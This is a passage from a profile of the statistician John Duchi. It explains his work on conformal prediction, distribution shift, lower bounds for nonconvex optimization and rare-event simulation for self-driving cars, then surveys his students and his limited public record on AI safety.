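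If τ is 4 and the model predicts 20, the set runs from 16 to 24. The guarantee requires the new case and the calibration examples to be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The guarantee holds even for a terrible model, but the sets will be very wide.

Coverage of 90% is again an average. In the speech example, overall coverage is 90% if the sets contain the right answer for 95% of the majority and 45% of the minority. Vovk proved that this problem has no complete solution. When inputs vary continuously, a method that guarantees 90% coverage at every input, for every distribution, must return infinitely large sets at least 90% of the time.

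In *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction*, Duchi (2025) studies weaker guarantees that are possible. The standard guarantee averages over all possible calibration samples, but a company may draw one sample and keep using it. With 1,000 calibration examples, an earlier bound by Vovk gives 95% confidence that coverage is at most 3.9 percentage points below the target, whatever the target is. Duchi's refinement takes the target into account and lowers the maximum shortfall to 2.8 points for a 90% target and 1.3 points for a 99% target. The shortfall shrinks roughly like √(α(1 − α)/n), the best possible rate, where α is the allowed error rate and n is the number of calibration examples.

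He also lets the threshold depend on the input, by estimating from the calibration data how high the scores run for different kinds of cases. For d groups, the shortfall within each group is at most of order

√(α(1 − α)/share · d log n / n)

where "share" is the group's share of the population. For a group that makes up 1% of the population, this is ten times as large as for the population as a whole. Duchi proves that the rate is essentially optimal, but concludes from experiments that methods which are both valid and fast to compute still need work.

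### When the calibration data are out of date

None of this helps if new cases come from a different distribution. Cauchois and colleagues built 95% intervals on nine public datasets, then reweighted the test data along the direction in which the inputs varied most. Even under small shifts, the intervals frequently covered fewer than 95% of the true values, sometimes far fewer.

Their remedy applies the DRO idea to the threshold. The misses now take the place of the minority in the speech example. By the same arithmetic, a shift within the chi-square ball of radius ρ = 0.5 can raise the miss rate of a 90% set from 10% to 40%. To keep 90% coverage under all such shifts, the threshold must move up to a higher percentile β of the calibration scores, where

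β − √(2ρβ(1 − β)) = 1 − α

For ρ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, β is about 99.2%. The correction is easy to compute because β doesn't depend on the model or the data. If the real shift stays inside the ball, coverage falls below the target by at most an amount of order 1/n. The correction makes the prediction sets wider, and the threshold now depends on very few examples, since only about eight of 1,000 calibration scores lie above it. The size of the ball is again the weak point. Cauchois and colleagues give a procedure for estimating a plausible amount of shift but call it "still heuristic".

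Online conformal prediction doesn't require choosing a ball, but it needs the right answer after each prediction. With α = 0.1, a simple rule lowers the threshold by 0.1η after every hit and raises it by 0.9η after every miss, where η is a step size. Nine hits and one miss cancel out, so the threshold stops drifting only when one prediction in ten is a miss. If the scores stay bounded, the long-run miss rate approaches 10% even if an adversary picks the data, though the misses may come in clusters.

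Each of these adjustments is a gradient step on a convex loss, so the problem has the same online setting as AdaGrad. Duchi lists a 2025 conference paper on this approach, "Online conformal prediction via online optimization", written with his students Felipe Areces and Chris Mohri and with Tatsunori Hashimoto. "Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction" (2026), which cites Duchi's coverage paper, studies guarantees for a given training sample in the online setting.

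Researchers have also applied conformal methods to language models. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) cites one work on guarantees that a model's statements are factual and another on guiding models interactively. Exchangeability is hard to satisfy for a chatbot because people's questions change over time, so the standard guarantee doesn't cover this year's questions if the threshold was set using last year's.

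## Students, collaborators and his public record on AI safety

Duchi did most of his work on changing data with his students and postdocs. As of May 2026, the *Students and Postdoctoral Researchers* page of his website listed seven current doctoral students and 18 former members of his group. Fourteen of the 18 did their PhDs with him, and of those, four have academic posts and eight work at technology companies. His home page mentions "dozens" of PhD graduates, which is hard to reconcile with that list.

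### The research group

Hongseok Namkoong (PhD 2019) was Duchi's main partner on distributionally robust optimization (DRO) and is now an assistant professor at Columbia University's business school. Tatsunori Hashimoto, a postdoc from 2016 to 2019, worked with both of them on a version of DRO for hidden subgroups. Duchi and Percy Liang, a Stanford computer scientist, jointly supervised Hashimoto and, in 2019, Fanny Yang. Hashimoto is now an assistant professor at Stanford and Yang at ETH Zurich. Duchi, Yang, Liang and two students wrote *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), about models' tendency to lose accuracy on ordinary inputs when they are trained to resist altered ones.

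Feng Ruan (PhD 2019), who worked with Duchi on the finer measure of difficulty under local privacy, is an assistant professor at Northwestern University. Hilal Asi (PhD 2022) is a research scientist at Apple and still writes about privacy with Duchi. Several of their earlier papers cover stochastic methods that are less sensitive to a poorly chosen step size. Yu Bai (PhD 2019) is a researcher at OpenAI. Duchi's CV lists no joint papers with Bai.

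Daniel Levy (PhD 2022), Duchi's coauthor on the geometry of AdaGrad, co-founded Safe Superintelligence, the startup of former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The CV lists Levy as the company's president. Yair Carmon (PhD 2020) is an assistant professor at Tel Aviv University and a researcher at the company. Levy and Carmon had previously worked with Duchi on making DRO practical for large datasets. By August 2026, Safe Superintelligence had raised $7 billion and had offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026).

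### The limits of gradient descent

Carmon's best-known work with Duchi is about nonconvex functions. Finding the minimum of such a function is infeasible in general. Even if the function is smooth, getting within ε of the lowest value can take on the order of (1/ε)^d queries, where d is the number of parameters. With 100 parameters and ε = 0.1, that is roughly 10¹⁰⁰ queries.

Researchers therefore often settle for a near-stationary point, where the function is almost flat:

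‖gradient of f at x‖ ≤ ε

A stationary point may be a good minimum, a poor one, or a saddle from which f still falls in some direction. In a few problems, such as filling in the missing entries of a matrix, researchers can prove that certain kinds of stationary points are close to the global minimum.

Gradient descent finds a near-stationary point of a function f fairly quickly. Suppose the gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance and f starts at most Δ above its lowest value. While the gradient is longer than ε, a step of 1/L times the gradient lowers f by at least ε²/(2L). Since f can't fall by more than Δ in total, the method needs at most 2LΔ/ε² steps. With L = Δ = 1, that is 20,000 steps for ε = 0.01 and two million for ε = 0.001.

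Carmon, Duchi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points I* that no algorithm can do much better. For every algorithm, there is a function of this kind on which it needs at least a constant times LΔ/ε² queries. This holds even if the algorithm uses randomness and receives all the higher derivatives at each point it queries. Plain gradient descent is therefore optimal in the worst case, up to a constant factor, and a better guarantee requires stronger assumptions about the function.

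The proof uses a function whose T parameters form a chain and all start at zero. Initially, only the first entry of the gradient is nonzero, so it gives no information about the other parameters. Once the algorithm moves the first parameter, the second entry becomes nonzero, and so on. The gradient's length stays above ε until the algorithm reaches the last link, which takes at least T steps. Each link requires a decrease in f of order ε²/L, so a total decrease of Δ allows about LΔ/ε² links.

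An algorithm might try to skip ahead by moving in directions that the gradient hasn't pointed to yet. Carmon and colleagues prevent this by rotating the chain inside a space with many more dimensions than the chain has links, so a guessed direction almost never lines up with the next link. The result therefore requires many parameters. With only two parameters, a simple grid search takes about 1/ε queries, or 1,000 instead of a million for ε = 0.001. Large neural networks have enough parameters, but their losses may not look like the chain.

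In a companion paper, *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points II* (2017), the same group asked how much extra smoothness helps methods that use only function values and gradients. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors, and its limits apply to deterministic methods.

| What changes at a limited rate | No method can beat | Best method known in 2017 | Gradients needed at ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
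| The gradient | ε^(−2) | ε^(−2) | 1,000,000 |
| Second derivatives too | ε^(−12/7) | ε^(−7/4) | 139,000 to 178,000 |
| Third derivatives too | ε^(−8/5) | ε^(−5/3) | 63,000 to 100,000 |

The last limit holds no matter how smooth the function is. A version of Newton's method needs about ε^(−3/2) steps, or 32,000, but it uses second derivatives, and each step can take a great deal of computation when there are many parameters. Convexity reduces the number of steps far more than smoothness does. For a convex function whose gradient changes at a limited rate, an accelerated form of gradient descent needs only about 1/ε steps, or 1,000.

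All these results assume exact gradients, but engineers train neural networks with noisy ones. Duchi, Carmon and others studied the noisy case in "Lower bounds for non-convex stochastic optimization", published in a journal in 2023.

### Estimating how often a self-driving car crashes

Aman Sinha (PhD 2020) worked with Duchi mostly on robustness and testing. In one project, they developed a way to estimate a self-driving car's crash rate before it goes on the road. Sinha founded the company Trustworthy AI and now works at Waymo, which runs self-driving taxis.

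Crashes are so rare that a test fleet might have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, or even hundreds of billions, to demonstrate its safety. Proving the software correct is no easy way out either, because nobody can fully define "correct". Suppose a car runs a red light to get away from an out-of-control truck and hurts no one. It has broken a rule and may still have done the right thing. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, therefore estimate a probability instead:

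p = P₀(f(X) ≤ γ)

Here X is a traffic scenario, P₀ is the distribution of ordinary traffic, f(X) is the shortest time to collision during a simulated drive, and γ is the threshold for danger. Matthew O'Kelly was at the University of Pennsylvania, and the other authors were Namkoong, Duchi and Russ Tedrake of MIT.

Plain simulation draws scenarios from P₀ and counts the dangerous ones. To estimate p with a relative error of r, it needs about 1/(p·r²) runs. If p is one in 100,000 and r is 10%, that is ten million runs, nearly all of them uneventful.

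The remedy is to simulate unusually dangerous traffic and correct for it afterwards. If the altered distribution P_θ makes a scenario ten times as common as it is under P₀, each occurrence counts for only a tenth. The adversary in DRO also moves weight toward bad cases, but there the shifted distribution is the one the model has to cope with. Here the correction undoes the shift. The best P_θ would contain only dangerous scenarios, in their natural proportions, but constructing it would require knowing p already. The researchers approach it step by step with an older technique, the cross-entropy method:

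1. Draw a batch of scenarios from the current P_θ and simulate them.
2. Pick out the most dangerous ones (the worst 1% in the main experiment).
3. Weight each of these by P₀/P_θ and shift P_θ toward them.
4. Repeat, keep the P_θ whose worst 1% was the most dangerous, and estimate p from a fresh batch with the same weights.

They tried this on a simulated two-kilometer stretch of Interstate 80 in California, with one self-driving car and five others that imitated human drivers recorded on that highway. The search could change the cars' starting positions, angles and speeds, as well as 404 numbers that controlled how those five drove. The search learned to box in the self-driving car and to speed up the cars behind it by 20%.

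The altered traffic produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain simulation. The simulator can also run faster than real time on many processors at once. With P processors, O'Kelly and colleagues estimated that the whole system would be 10P to 300P times as fast as real-world testing.

The speedup over plain simulation doesn't count the runs used in the search. For a car that steered mainly by lidar, a laser sensor, the researchers spent 100 rounds of 5,000 runs on the search and then 100,000 runs on the estimate. At the strictest threshold they got 20 ± 9 dangerous events per million drives, compared with 20 ± 14 from 100,000 plain runs. Plain simulation with all 600,000 runs would have had an error of only about 5 per million, so the search saves runs here only if many more follow it. For a car that steered by camera, they used 20,000 runs for the search and 50,000 for the estimate.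 Plain simulation would have needed roughly 180,000 runs or more for the same precision, so the method saved runs even with the search included. That saving also matters more, since camera simulations ran about 15 times slower.

A bigger limit is the traffic model, P₀. The margins of error cover only random variation within the simulation, not errors in P₀. The highway recordings include no self-driving cars, so they can't show how people behave around one. If human drivers cut in front of a cautious self-driving car more often than they cut in front of each other, the estimate will be too low, and more runs won't fix it. O'Kelly and colleagues accept that p means little without a good P₀, but point out that the search can find dangerous scenarios even when P₀ is somewhat wrong. The method is therefore easier to trust for finding weaknesses than for certifying a crash rate.

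In 2019 O'Kelly, Sinha and Justin Norden followed this up with a paper on testing vehicles as black boxes. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) cites both the follow-up and the original. In 2020 Sinha, O'Kelly, Tedrake and Duchi published another sampling method for safety-critical systems.

### What Duchi has said about AI safety

Much of Duchi's work since about 2016 counts as AI safety if the term includes reliability. He lists three goals on his home page. One is to develop tools "to assess and guarantee the validity of" machine-learned systems, and the confidence people should have in them. The other two are to use scarce resources such as computation and privacy well, and to build optimization methods that work on a wide range of problems.

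His NSF grant on robustness and confidence is the clearest statement of what he means by validity. In the abstract, NSF explicitly mentions safety, alongside robustness and calibration. Besides DRO and conformal prediction, the plan included using cheap unlabeled data to make models more robust, an idea that Duchi, Carmon, Liang and others had pursued in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019). The plan also included a curriculum on building trustworthy systems for students and engineers.

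Duchi was more direct in an interview for Stanford Magazine's *The Devil's in the Data* (2022). He was discussing a Facebook system that had labeled a video of a Black man as being about primates, presumably because its training data contained too few Black men. Companies that rely on limited data "do deserve some flack", Duchi said, but he put part of the blame on his own profession: "we haven't really actually developed the tools to prevent this." He said that properly representing the people these models will affect is a major challenge of our time.

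These are all concerns about models that make mistakes. Much of the current debate is instead about whether people can keep control of very capable AI systems, and how governments should regulate the companies that build them. A search for interviews, talks, open letters and other statements by Duchi on those questions turned up nothing. His CV lists more than 80 invited talks between 2009 and 2024, nearly all at universities or at meetings on statistics, optimization and machine learning, and none at an event devoted to AI safety. The search could easily have missed a remark in a lecture or a name on a long list of signatories. For example, it did not establish whether he signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, the 2023 declaration that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

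Duchi is missing from two Stanford sources on AI safety, but that is not evidence of what he thinks about AI risk. In October 2026 he was not among the three directors and 18 affiliated faculty on the Stanford Center for AI Safety's *Our People* page, although several researchers there work on validating autonomous systems, a subject close to his work with Sinha. He was also not among the 12 professors named in *Progress Toward Safe and Reliable AI* (2019), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), but one of the article's examples was work by Hashimoto, Namkoong, Liang and a fourth author that used DRO to protect minorities without demographic labels.

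Duchi's links to AI safety through funding and his students' jobs are also indirect. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, helped pay for the 2020 paper on robustness and accuracy, but Duchi's own support for it came from the Office of Naval Research. In the 2019 paper on unlabeled data, the Open Philanthropy funding went to Liang and to the student Aditi Raghunathan. Levy and Carmon made their own decisions to work at Safe Superintelligence, as Bai did to work at OpenAI.
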